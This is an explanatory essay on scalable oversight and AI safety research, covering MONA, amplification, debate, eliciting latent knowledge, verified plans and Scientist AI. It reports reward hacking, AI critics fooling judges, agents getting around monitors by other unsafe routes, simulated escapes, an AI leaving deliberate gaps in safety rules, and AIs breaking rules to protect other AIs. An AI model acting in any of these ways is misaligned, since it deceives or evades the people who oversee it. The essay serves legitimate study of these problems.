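Agents trained with MONA miss good strategies that nobody understands. The standard example is move 37 by AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, in the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players first thought it was a mistake but later recognised it as brilliant. An overseer who rated moves by human judgement would probably have given it a low score.

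The loss may be smaller than this suggests, because people can often recognise a good plan they would not have thought of. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, noted that Lee and the commentators took move 37 seriously once they saw it. Some openings discovered by AI programs make sense to people only after about ten more moves. Filan proposed measuring the loss, at least for Go, by training a program on a strong amateur's approval and seeing how far it surpassed the amateur.

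According to a theorem in the DeepMind paper, MONA earns at least as much reward as the expert in every situation if approval equals the expert's expected future reward and the optimisation is perfect. For example, suppose an expert would normally take an action worth 5, but can see that another action would be worth 7 if the expert took over afterwards. A system that imitates the expert takes the first action, while MONA takes the second.

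MONA can match ordinary reinforcement learning if the approval equals the future reward that the best possible policy would earn. But if the reward is flawed, the policy that earns the most may earn it by reward hacking, and this kind of approval would bring back the hacks. MONA removes the incentive for multi-step hacks only if the approval gives no credit for reward the agent could later earn by hacking.

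Adding MONA to existing training is fairly simple. Developers split each recorded run into single steps, add the approval for each step to its reward and train as usual. This fits DeepMind's preference, stated in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, for safety methods that are easy to apply to current systems. The main expense is collecting good approval. Much chatbot training is already similar, because people rate single responses and the model learns to earn high ratings.

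The bigger obstacle is that MONA agents look worse when judged by training reward. A developer who compared the two software agents this way would choose the one that cheated, and would discover the cheating only by running better tests. Where results can be checked reliably, as with computer-verified proofs, an ordinarily trained agent has little to exploit, so MONA would mostly reduce performance. In management or open-ended research, where nobody can fully check the result, MONA might produce the better agent. A developer acting alone would therefore probably use MONA only for tasks where it distrusted its own measurements.

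Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of early 2025, because the risks were still limited. That advice is harder to defend now that OpenAI's agents have broken into another company to find the answers to a test. But there is still little evidence that MONA would help in such cases. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to test it on realistic tasks, but that training language models over many steps was too difficult at the time.

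Competition could also discourage a developer from using the method, even if it believed in it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* calls for shared standards to prevent a race to the bottom on safety. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah hope that a coalition will support building agents that are less powerful than they could be, as long as people still expect to get the benefits they want. They call this hope a gamble.

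## Judging plans that people cannot follow

MONA depends on an overseer who can tell which actions are useful. Suppose the grid agent proposes replacing 300,000 lines of control software with code that no engineer can understand. If the engineers reject the proposal, they lose any benefit the new code would have brought. If they accept it because the predicted control-room readings look good, they are relying on readings that the planner could fake, as in Christiano's 2018 design.

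Researchers in scalable oversight try to avoid this choice. They look for ways for a weaker overseer to judge the work of a stronger system, usually with help from AI.

### Iterated amplification

Christiano's own proposal, iterated amplification, starts with a person and an AI assistant that can answer only simple questions. The person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the assistant and combines the answers. "Should we install this code?" might become:

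- In which situations does the new code act differently from the old code?
- Does it keep the voltage within limits in each of those situations?
- Does any part of it change a sensor, a safety threshold or a test?

These are still too hard to answer for 300,000 lines, so the copies split them again. One copy lists the files that store thresholds, and another checks whether a particular function writes to any of them. If every question splits into ten, four rounds of splitting produce 10,000 questions small enough for a person to answer.

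Nobody could ask 10,000 questions about every action, so a second step, distillation, trains a new assistant to directly give the answer that the person and the old assistants reached together. The new assistant replaces the old ones, and the cycle repeats. AlphaZero's network learns from its tree search in much the same way. If each cycle saves one level of splitting, the assistant from the fourth cycle can directly answer a question that would otherwise require the whole tree.

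Christiano wanted this amplified overseer to replace the people who score predicted observations in the 2018 design. It would judge actions by the reasons for them, and because the assistant improves alongside the planner, the overseer might keep up with what the planner knows. Christiano acknowledged that this would require solving several research problems. Amplification must not add much overhead, other techniques have to remove rare bad behaviour from the trained networks, and researchers need a usable definition of "bad", for which his leading candidate was behaviour that resists correction.

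Small errors could ruin the result. If each of the 10,000 answers has a 99.99 per cent chance of being right and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion is right only 37 per cent of the time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, objected that distillation could also go wrong in subtle ways, and that a flawed assistant would then help train the next one. It is also unclear how much of good judgement can be split into parts. An experienced operator may distrust a plan without being able to say which step is wrong.

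### Debate

In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, one AI defends a plan, a second attacks it by looking for the question that matters, and a judge picks the winner. Developers train both AIs to win. For example, the defender might say that the new code never loosens a threshold. The critic names a function that does, and the defender replies that the function runs only during tests. The critic then points to the line where the live system calls it, so the judge has to check only that line.

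Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, gives some support to this idea. If both debaters argue perfectly, a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE, a very large class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little of the debate the judge has to read. Suppose the answer depends on a computation with a billion elementary steps. The first debater, Alice, writes down the result of every step. The second, Bob, points to one that he says is wrong. The judge reads the number of that step, which takes 30 bits, and then three more bits for Alice's result and its two inputs. In general:

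bits the judge reads ≤ log₂(number of steps) + 3

The proof assumes all-powerful debaters, so Bob can always find an error if there is one. It also assumes that the question is already an exact computation, unlike "Will this code serve the public well?"

Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated-arguments problem in 2020, with an example about prime numbers. Alice takes the product of two enormous primes and claims that it is prime. She divides its possible factors into ranges and claims that each range contains none. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, so at least one of her claims is false. Her opponent, Bob, would have to factor the number to find out which, and no publicly known method can do that in a reasonable time. Obfuscated arguments also appeared unplanned in early experiments.

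### Arguments that survive a few errors

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that Bob doesn't have to find the error. Alice still splits her claim into subclaims, but Bob only states how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If she is right, her reward is proportional to how far off his probability was.

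Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater can tell which. Bob gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. The one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is only 10 percentage points off and Alice earns little. She can no longer benefit from a flaw she can't locate.

However, Bob can also use low probabilities to defeat a correct argument if it is fragile. The guarantee for an honest Alice therefore requires her argument to be stable. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then:

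chance that the conclusion is wrong ≤ ρ × ε

A low ρ means a stable argument. If a conclusion rests on a majority vote of studies and two-thirds of them support it, ρ is 4. If it depends on all ten subclaims being true, ρ is 10. The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which left an error in the main theorem. A corrected version appeared in July 2026.

Three of the researchers who found the error then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), Bob can either show that Alice's argument is too fragile, in which case she loses, or choose a subclaim to debate further. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support her. If the majority is against her, at least 17 of those 66 claims are false, so a claim Bob picks at random has a more than one in four chance of being false. If she says that only 50 of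 the 99 support her, Bob can reject the argument as too fragile because a single error would overturn the result.

With three levels of this kind, Bob catches a lie in at least one of every 64 debates on average. About 190 debates would be enough to catch it with 95 per cent probability, whereas the full tree contains 970,299 claims at the bottom level. Unlike the 2025 protocol's guarantee, which holds only on average, this one holds for every question. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do substantially better on these problems if it uses people's judgements only as answers to look up. Further progress would have to exploit some known structure in how people judge.

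Stability is a serious restriction for engineering. Restarting a power network after a blackout may require ten steps that all have to work, and if each of those depends on ten more, debate takes no less work than checking everything. Engineers could ask the planner for backups and separate tests at each stage, so that no single step is decisive. That would make the argument easier to judge and probably make the plan safer.

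A debater can win honestly and still be unsafe. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater could pursue a hidden aim through the information it reveals, even if every statement it makes is true and relevant.

### Experiments with human and AI judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent experiment with people. The 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar technology, and about half began with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, and a weighted vote among several people who had read the debate reached 65.3 per cent. Consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, made no significant difference.

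The improvement is real, but guessing would score 50 per cent, so a single judge who has read a debate is still a poor safeguard. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85 to 90 per cent, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be due to chance. When similar AI judges discussed their answers, those in a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than those in a mistaken minority.

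Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps. One AI proposed an answer to a programming or logic problem, another agreed or disagreed with it, and a weaker AI judged whether it was correct. The last column shows how much the judge's score changed compared with consultancy, on a measure that weighs correct and incorrect answers equally.

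| Debater and judge | Debater solves alone, per cent | Judge solves alone, per cent | Change in judge's score, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B and 20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them. Neither condition held in the two pairings of critic and judge where debate failed. A single critique worked as well as a longer exchange. This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairings, but developers could test for both conditions before relying on debate.

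A judge that does well on ordinary answers may still fail once a planner has trained against it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026). RLAIF is reinforcement learning in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The researchers used a weaker judge to train a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with the model working either alone or against a critic that was another copy of it.

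Without the critic, accuracy peaked at 72.6 per cent and then declined while the reward kept rising. With the critic, accuracy reached 74.7 per cent and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers gave an accuracy of 77.3 per cent. The judge solved only 66.7 per cent of the problems itself, so it supervised a model that was better than the judge at solving them. The stable accuracy matters more than the two-point gain, because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop training.

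The critic could also exploit the judge. In early runs, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time because the judge favoured length. A 150-word limit fixed this but also prevented the critic from explaining complicated errors. Kenton and colleagues think that unless developers restrict the debaters, debate training will probably teach them to fool the judge.

### How oversight scales with the capability gap

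Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the chance of successful oversight changes as the overseen system gets stronger. They borrowed Elo ratings from chess. A model gets one rating, G, for its skill as an overseer in a particular game and another, H, for its skill at defeating oversight:

chance that the overseer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G) / 400))

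An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower has a 9 per cent chance. The two ratings can rise at different rates as general ability increases. In a game about hiding malicious code, greater ability helped the attacker more than the overseer. In debates about common misconceptions, more capable judges performed better, but more capable debaters were no more successful at misleading them. On another set of questions, general ability made little difference to either side.

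A large gap could be divided into smaller ones. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, however. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage over a system of equal general ability, and the final system is 400 points stronger overall. If both ratings rise one point for each point of general ability, the formula gives:

| Steps | Chance of success at each step, per cent | Chance that all succeed, per cent |
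|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 76 | 58 |
| 4 | 85 | 52 |
| 10 | 89 | 31 |

Two steps of oversight work better than one, but ten work worse. Engels and colleagues applied the method to their measured ratings and estimated that, at a gap of 400 points, oversight would succeed 51.7 per cent of the time in debate, 13.5 per cent in the social deception game Mafia, 10.0 per cent for hidden malicious code and 9.4 per cent for a simulated escape from an AI company. The rates fell further for stronger systems.

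The exact figures are weak evidence about today's models, because the games were simple, the models are now old, and in the simulated escape a model only described what it would do. The calculation also assumes that failures at different steps are independent. If all the models share a blind spot, adding steps doesn't help. The results are still a reason not to assume that each generation of AI can safely oversee the next. Iterated amplification also relies on some form of this assumption.

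### Eliciting latent knowledge

Debate and amplification help an overseer reason about a plan, but the overseer may still miss facts that appear only in the planner's world model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that Christiano founded, regards this problem as central to alignment and made it the subject of its first technical report.

In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and chooses a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. But a thief could take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The footage would show only a diamond, though the predictor may have to represent the theft to predict the footage correctly. The overseer needs that information, and eliciting latent knowledge means getting the predictor to report it.

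An obvious approach is to train a second network, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People supply the correct answers in cases they can check. Two quite different reporters would do well in this training:

- An honest reporter finds the part of the predictor's state that represents the diamond and translates it into words.
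- A human simulator works out what a person watching the footage would believe, and gives that answer.

A model that reports the truth and a human simulator, which reports what a person would believe, give identical answers whenever the person is right. They differ when the footage is misleading, which is when the overseer most needs the truth. Sending someone into the vault or using amplified overseers to label harder cases would help. But a human simulator would then learn to predict what these better-informed people believe, and it would still fail in cases that even they could not judge correctly.

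Labelling mistakes make this worse. Suppose people answer 1,000 training questions and get 10 wrong. The honest reporter's answers differ from those 10 labels, so it scores 99 per cent. The human simulator repeats the mistakes and scores 100 per cent, so training favours it. Penalising complicated reporters may not help, since predicting a person's opinion could be simpler than translating an unfamiliar world model.

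Christiano gives a similar example from astronomy. A network that predicts the planets' positions accurately has probably captured something like the law of gravity. If people who don't know the law train the network to explain itself, they can reward only explanations that sound plausible to them.

### Where ARC's research stands

ARC now hopes to avoid relying on human answers by explaining mathematically why a network behaves as it does. In the vault, the predicted footage normally looks good because the diamond is there. If an explanation of the network captured this, a detector could raise an alarm when the footage looked good for some other reason. This idea is called mechanistic anomaly detection.

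ARC also wants to estimate how often a model will do something catastrophic. *Low Probability Estimation*, by a former ARC researcher, considers risks too rare to show up reliably in 10,000 tests. Engineers face the same difficulty when they review a quantilizer's base distribution. An estimate calculated from the network's weights could reveal the risk even if no one had observed a failure, and developers could then train the model to reduce it.

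Progress so far has mostly been on networks with random weights. An ARC researcher reported in 2026 that ARC can estimate the average output of simple random networks more efficiently than by running them on sample inputs. ARC has opened a public contest to improve these methods. Trained networks are harder because their weights contain learned structure, and the researcher wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding and using such structure. ARC had also spent very little time on realistic data or on what its methods should align a model to. Mechanistic anomaly detection was mostly on hold, and the researcher could not say how it would work.

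Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he describes the agenda as two bets. The first is that every regularity in a computation has an explanation, which he thinks is very likely true. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network, and he puts the chance of this at less than 50 per cent. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete.

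In the comments, Christiano says that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks. He also describes how an explanation might expose an attempted takeover. Overseers would ask how likely an investigation is to find something terribly wrong, and the estimate would jump when the attempt began. This approach fails if the model can also deceive the investigators, so the vault problem remains open.

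### Plans that nobody can evaluate

Debate assumes that a judge can recognise a flaw once someone points to it. According to *Returning to ARC*, even researchers who are optimistic about current oversight methods expect this assumption to fail at some point. An overseer might hear one AI warn of an attack and another call the warning a false alarm, and have no way to tell which is right. Nobody knows how capable AI has to be before this happens.

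People often trust experts whose reasoning they can't follow, and replace them if the results are bad. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano said this may not work with AI systems that are collectively much more powerful than people, because the first clear sign of failure might be that the systems have taken control of whatever people would use to replace them.

ARC suggests that overseers may be able to evaluate a plan without understanding it. Christiano expects the full explanation of a chess-playing network to be unreadable, but he thinks a computer could use it to estimate the network's chance of winning without playing the games. Similarly, a computer could check a formal proof about a plan even if no person could follow the proof.

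Others would rather avoid the problem by designing AI systems instead of searching for them. Machine learning searches through possible networks for one that scores well, and nobody knows in advance why the network it finds works. Engineers, by contrast, design aeroplanes and microwave ovens from parts whose purposes they understand. Supporters of design argue that we could directly inspect the reasoning of an AI built this way instead of inferring its honesty from its answers.

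Christiano replied that search was badly outperforming design in AI, and that there was no record of competitive designs to build on. He thought AI designers might eventually narrow the gap. Until then, he preferred to prepare for the case where dangerous search is unavoidable, and said he would turn to design if making search safe looked hopeless. The leading systems of 2026 still come from large-scale training, so competitive pressure still favours search.

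Design might not remove the problem anyway. A system that has new ideas must search through possible ideas, and one that learns from a book acquires concepts its designers never wrote. Supporters of design accept this kind of search inside a system and object mainly to using search to create the whole architecture. But a researcher who works on a hand-coded learning algorithm replied that the alignment problems, including extracting what the system knows, remain very hard even with such an algorithm.

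## Proving plans safe against a model of the world

In a 2024 paper, *Towards guaranteed safe AI*, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed an approach to AI safety based on computer-checked proofs. Under this approach, the planner can search as hard as its designers want, but no plan is carried out until a checker has confirmed a proof that the plan is safe.

The approach needs three things:

- The world model has to be written in mathematics, with variables that people can write rules about. MuZero's learned states would not do.
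- A safety specification is a rule, in a formal language, that the results of a plan must satisfy.
- A verifier checks a proof that the plan obeys the rule in every future the world model allows, or that the probability of breaking it stays below a limit.

The planner can remain an untrusted neural network, since the verifier examines only its plans.

### One grid action

Suppose the grid agent wants to test an ageing sensor on a power line. The test signal would trip the line's protective shutdown, so the agent has to loosen the shutdown threshold first. The engineers have a rule that nobody may loosen a threshold while the line is live. In linear temporal logic, which adds ideas such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic, they could write it as:

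G (live → ¬loosen)

G means "at every step", the arrow means "implies" and ¬ means "not". The world model records whether the line is live and what its threshold is, and describes how each command changes both.

The agent proposes to loosen the threshold, open the breaker to disconnect the line, run the test, restore the threshold and close the breaker. *SafeInferCom* (Xu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) checks robot plans with a verifier that labels each plan unsafe, safe but short of the goal, or valid. If a plan fails, the verifier also returns the first step that went wrong. Here it would return "unsafe, step 1", because the line is still live at that point. The agent swaps the first two steps, and the new plan is valid.

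A third plan opens the breaker, loosens the threshold, runs the test and closes the breaker without ever restoring the threshold. It is also valid. The rule forbids the act of loosening a threshold on a live line, but it allows a line to go live with a threshold that is already loose. The engineers should have written:

G (live → threshold ≤ normal limit)

The third plan now fails at its last step. But the agent could instead recalibrate the sensor to read 20 per cent low, which has the same effect as raising the threshold by 25 per cent. If the world model has no variable for calibration, the verifier will pass that plan under either rule.

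### Bounds on the probability of harm

Real breakers sometimes stick, so a proof that the line is dead may be impossible. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's research thesis from May 2026, suggests specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. If the limit is one in a million and the breaker sticks once in 10,000 attempts, the plan fails. Suppose the agent then adds a check with a separate voltmeter, which misses a live line once in 1,000 checks. If the two faults are independent, the risk falls to one in 10 million and the plan passes.

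Multiplying two numbers is easy, but a grid has far too many possible futures to add up one by one. A certificate avoids this. It is a function V that gives every situation a number and meets two conditions:

- V is never negative, and it is at least 1 in any situation that breaks the rule.
- From every other situation, the expected value of V after the next step is no higher than V is now.

It follows that:

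chance that the plan ever breaks the rule ≤ V(start)

For the sensor test, V is 0.0000001 at the start, 0.001 if the breaker has stuck and 0 once the line is dead. The checker confirms that a 1 in 10,000 chance of the breaker sticking gives V an expected value of 0.0000001, so V doesn't rise on average.

Finding such a function can be very hard, but checking one is much easier. An untrusted AI can therefore search for one, since a wrong answer will fail the check. Ammann thinks certificates of this general kind, with a neural network as the function, may work where a conventional proof is infeasible. One example is showing that a neural network controlling a power grid keeps it stable.

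### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest public test of these ideas is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds high-risk research. Dalrymple designed the programme, and Nora Ammann now directs it. It runs from mid-2024 to late 2027.

The original aim was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let other AI act in a business or a public service only under a mathematical guarantee. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only in this way. The programme has changed a great deal since then:

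| Track | Original plan | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tooling | A language and software for world models, specifications and proofs | Continues with a wider scope and an extra £18 million |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit to develop the AI for the gatekeeper | Cancelled |
| Applications | Gatekeepers for energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications | Eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million |

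In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained the first cancellation. Each new commercial model had exceeded expectations, and Dalrymple expected that many of the skills the programme needed would arrive without its funding. The programme would probably have chosen none of the applicants.

The change in applications matters more for planners. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes nine teams working on guarantees for AI in safety-critical settings. ARIA let them finish their first phase but dropped the larger second phase because, according to its *Safeguarded AI*, the programme had assumed that companies might not make dangerous AI openly available, and they did. A gatekeeper can't protect against people who use the same AI without one. Ammann adds that timely international agreement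 on gatekeepers has become less likely.

Most of the money now goes towards making society harder to attack. The new projects range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android phones. They could stop a planner from breaking into a grid's computers, but they don't make the planner that runs the grid any safer.

ARIA reports less progress on the original aim. Its main example is a team working on medicine supply chains. The team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of their processes and is now testing tools with industrial partners. ARIA has not announced a planner that runs a real grid or supply chain under a verified limit on harm. Theoretical work continues, including a project at the University of Birmingham on certificates like V, which ARIA's *Funded projects* lists as active.

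### Checks on plans from language models

Researchers have already tried simpler versions of these checks on language models. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found problems at every stage, starting with the translation of rules into formal language.

On one benchmark, language models translated English into the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), a standard way to describe actions and goals to a computer. Only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of the translations had the right meaning. Many of the others were still grammatical, so a verifier would accept them and check plans against the wrong rule. Newer models may do better, but every rule has to be right. If a grid needs 200 rules and a model gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, the chance that all of them are right is 13 per cent.

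With a correct specification, checks can help while the model is still planning. Xu and colleagues noticed that language models sometimes work out a valid plan and then talk themselves out of it. Their system watches for words such as "wait" and "hmm", which often mark a change of direction, and does the following:

1. It pauses the model and saves its state.
2. It has the model write out, on a separate branch, the plan its reasoning implies so far.
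3. It sends this plan to the verifier.
4. It stops and keeps the plan if it is valid, or lets the model continue if the plan is safe but incomplete. If the plan is unsafe, the system tells the model which step failed, and if the errors persist it tells the model to plan again.

This solved more problems than letting the model plan once without help. Combining it with the usual method of correcting finished plans solved still more, and used less computation than correction alone. However, Xu and colleagues assume that every action has one known result and that the planner can observe everything, assumptions that do not hold for a power grid.

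Checks on physical behaviour can take much longer. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes training environments for robots and has to train a robot controller to test whether they are any good. One full run takes about 24 hours on eight graphics processors.

A runtime monitor works later, checking each action just before the agent takes it. In one study of household agents, a monitor cut unsafe actions by 65 per cent. But blocking an unsafe action doesn't make the agent finish its task safely. Dantas and colleagues measure this with the safe success rate:

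safe success rate = tasks completed correctly with no violation / all tasks

Dantas and colleagues studied agents that carry out transactions for customers. A monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents safely completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks because they found other unsafe routes to the same goal. The study calls this loss the verifier tax. Similarly, a grid agent that can't loosen a threshold might recalibrate the sensor instead.

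The size of the tax is uncertain because the figure comes from one study. Dantas and colleagues give seven of their nine main conclusions the lowest certainty grade. The mechanism is more plausible than the figure, since a monitor that judges one action at a time will miss harm that several permitted actions cause together.

### What a proof leaves out

*The Singapore Consensus* is a set of research priorities that Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) drew up after a conference of more than 100 participants. It distinguishes verification ("did I build the system right?") from validation ("did I build the right system?"). A proof provides verification but not validation.

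The second is hard because people can't state most of what they care about in a formula. Engineers already agree on what a threshold is, so the threshold rule was easy to write, although the first attempt was wrong. They have no formula for a grid that serves the public well, and the theorem by Marklund and colleagues suggests that a complete one might be extremely long. People can specify even simple goals incorrectly. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of failed robot tasks in which about a quarter involved a test for success that contradicted the instructions or included a requirement missing from them.

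People also have to choose the limits, because a verifier cannot determine what risk is acceptable. A one-in-a-million risk of a blackout may be acceptable to the company but not to a hospital on the line. Ammann's programme funds research on how the people affected could make such choices together.

The world model can be wrong too. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (Delgrange, 2026) gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot that learns its way around the main corridor, then notices a shortcut it has rarely used. Forklifts use the shortcut, but the robot has never seen one there. Its model predicts that the shortcut is safe, so a proof based on the model would wrongly conclude the same.

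Stronger search makes these gaps more dangerous. Dalrymple points out that an AI will find it much harder to cheat a proof checker than a set of software tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But a planner can still find harmful plans that satisfy the rule without cheating. On the points it covers, the guarantee is still stronger than anything a human overseer can offer. If the model is accurate, no amount of search will produce an approved plan that runs a live line with a loose threshold.

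### Smaller domains and weaker guarantees

One reply to this objection is to prove less. The best evidence that this works comes from HACMS, an American military research programme. Its engineers used software with proofs of correctness, including a small operating-system core named seL4, on real vehicles, one of them a helicopter with a crew. They did not try to prove that the helicopter would fly only worthwhile missions. According to Ammann, the verified parts held up under sustained attack by expert hackers.

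A similar restriction could apply to planners. Ammann describes a system with a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller, in which the proof covers how the three behave together. The main controller could be a powerful planner that nobody understands. Before each action, the monitor would use the world model to check whether the backup could still bring the grid to a safe state after it. If not, the backup would take over. This lets the planner use its full strength within a safe region, but it rules out any plan that the simpler backup couldn't recover from. Like CCO, the system needs a safe fallback, which a grid may not have.

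Another reply is to accept that the model is uncertain and include the uncertainty in the guarantee. Delgrange recommends building on safe policy improvement, which accepts a change only if it is an improvement under every world model that fits the data. Suppose the company has records of 3,000 breaker operations without a failure. At 95 per cent confidence, these fit any failure rate up to about 1 in 1,000, so the verifier has to assume the highest rate. With the voltmeter check, the risk of the sensor test is then one in a million, which only just meets the limit.

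Existing versions of this method need a lot of data and don't scale to large, general problems. They also cover only the models someone has included. If none of those models has forklifts in the shortcut, the shortcut can look safe in all of them and still be dangerous. Delgrange would have the verifier mark rarely visited places as uncertified, so that the robot stays out until it has learned more. Ammann would also have a monitor raise an alarm when observations stop matching the model, though the alarm may come after the plan has started. Scientist AI, a proposed predictor with no goals of its own, would estimate the chance of harm without requiring a proof.

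### Whether AI mathematicians remove the bottleneck

The remaining reply is to let AI do the formal work. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how much this approach has advanced. A year earlier, the usual objection to formal verification was that experts took too long to write proofs, but that objection is now much weaker.

Software is a closer comparison with planning. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, working from the compiled code that the computer runs. The proofs total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). In the process, Claude found hundreds of errors that earlier testing had missed.

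In both cases, people had already written most of the specification. Mathematicians agreed on the statement of the Riemann hypothesis. The libraries came with fuzz tests, which feed a program random inputs to see whether it crashes. According to OpenNET, Anthropic's researchers automatically converted each test into a formal claim that no input of up to 64 megabytes would cause a failure. "The program never crashes" means much the same for every program, but what counts as a good plan for a power grid depends on the grid and the people who use it.

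Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, conclude that specifications and models are now the bottleneck because proofs have become easier to produce. They work for a company that sells this kind of expertise, so they have an interest in this conclusion, but the evidence from language-model planning supports it. Recent progress has mostly solved the proving half of the problem.

AI can also help write the rule and the world model. Delgrange proposes a loop in which a language model drafts both, with the world model written as a small program. A verifier looks for contradictions and counterexamples, and the language model revises its drafts. People would then need to carefully read only the rule and the world model's assumptions, which may be far shorter than the plan or the proof. Ammann acknowledges that the benefit depends on how well aligned the AI is. An AI that drafts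 the rule for its own plans could leave a gap on purpose.

When proofs take little effort to produce, engineers can also test a rule more easily before relying on it. They could ask an AI to find plans that satisfy the threshold rule but leave the grid in a state they would reject. The AI would soon find the plan that never restores the threshold, and the engineers could correct the rule. It would not find the recalibrated sensor, because a search inside a world model can't find anything the model leaves out.

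## Building a predictor that has no goals

When engineers cannot prove that a plan is safe, they could ask an AI how likely the plan is to cause a blackout. They could rely on the answer only if the AI had no preference about what happened next, because a system that favoured the plan might understate the risk.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, founded the Montreal non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to build Scientist AI, which keeps the planner's world model but removes its interest in outcomes. Bengio's group first described the design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) compares it to the laws of physics, which can be used to predict where an apple will fall but have no preference about whether it hits the person underneath. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested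 AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal argument that such a system would be safe.

### Recording who said what

Language models first learn to continue human text. People write to persuade, sell and get their way, so a model that imitates them may acquire their drives. *AI Safety* (2026) suggests that this could explain why some AI systems break safety rules to protect other AI systems, even though doing so doesn't serve the user's goal.

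Scientist AI's training data would separate two kinds of record. Factual records are direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a particular source made a claim at a particular time. For example, the data would contain "The contractor wrote on 3 March that line 7 is safe" instead of "Line 7 is safe". This record is true even if the line is dangerous, and the line's safety is an unknown that the predictor has to estimate.

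Suppose half of all lines are faulty, and the contractor writes "safe" for 95 per cent of the sound ones and 80 per cent of the faulty ones. A model that imitates the contractor will write "safe" 87.5 per cent of the time. But a line the contractor calls safe has only a 54 per cent chance (0.475 / 0.875) of being sound. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* draws the same contrast between predicting the next words and predicting whether a statement is true.

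The 54 per cent is a Bayesian posterior, a probability updated to take account of evidence. For Scientist AI, the evidence is the whole training dataset, D:

Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D)

The prior, P₀, gives a starting probability to every possible causal model of the world, with higher probabilities for shorter models. Pₙ(y | x) is the resulting probability that statement y is true if x is true. No computer could calculate Pₙ exactly, so a neural network, Q, learns to approximate it. A second network generates intermediate statements, like the steps of a proof, and Q estimates the probability that each is true. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that only Q has to be neutral, because it evaluates whatever the other network generates.

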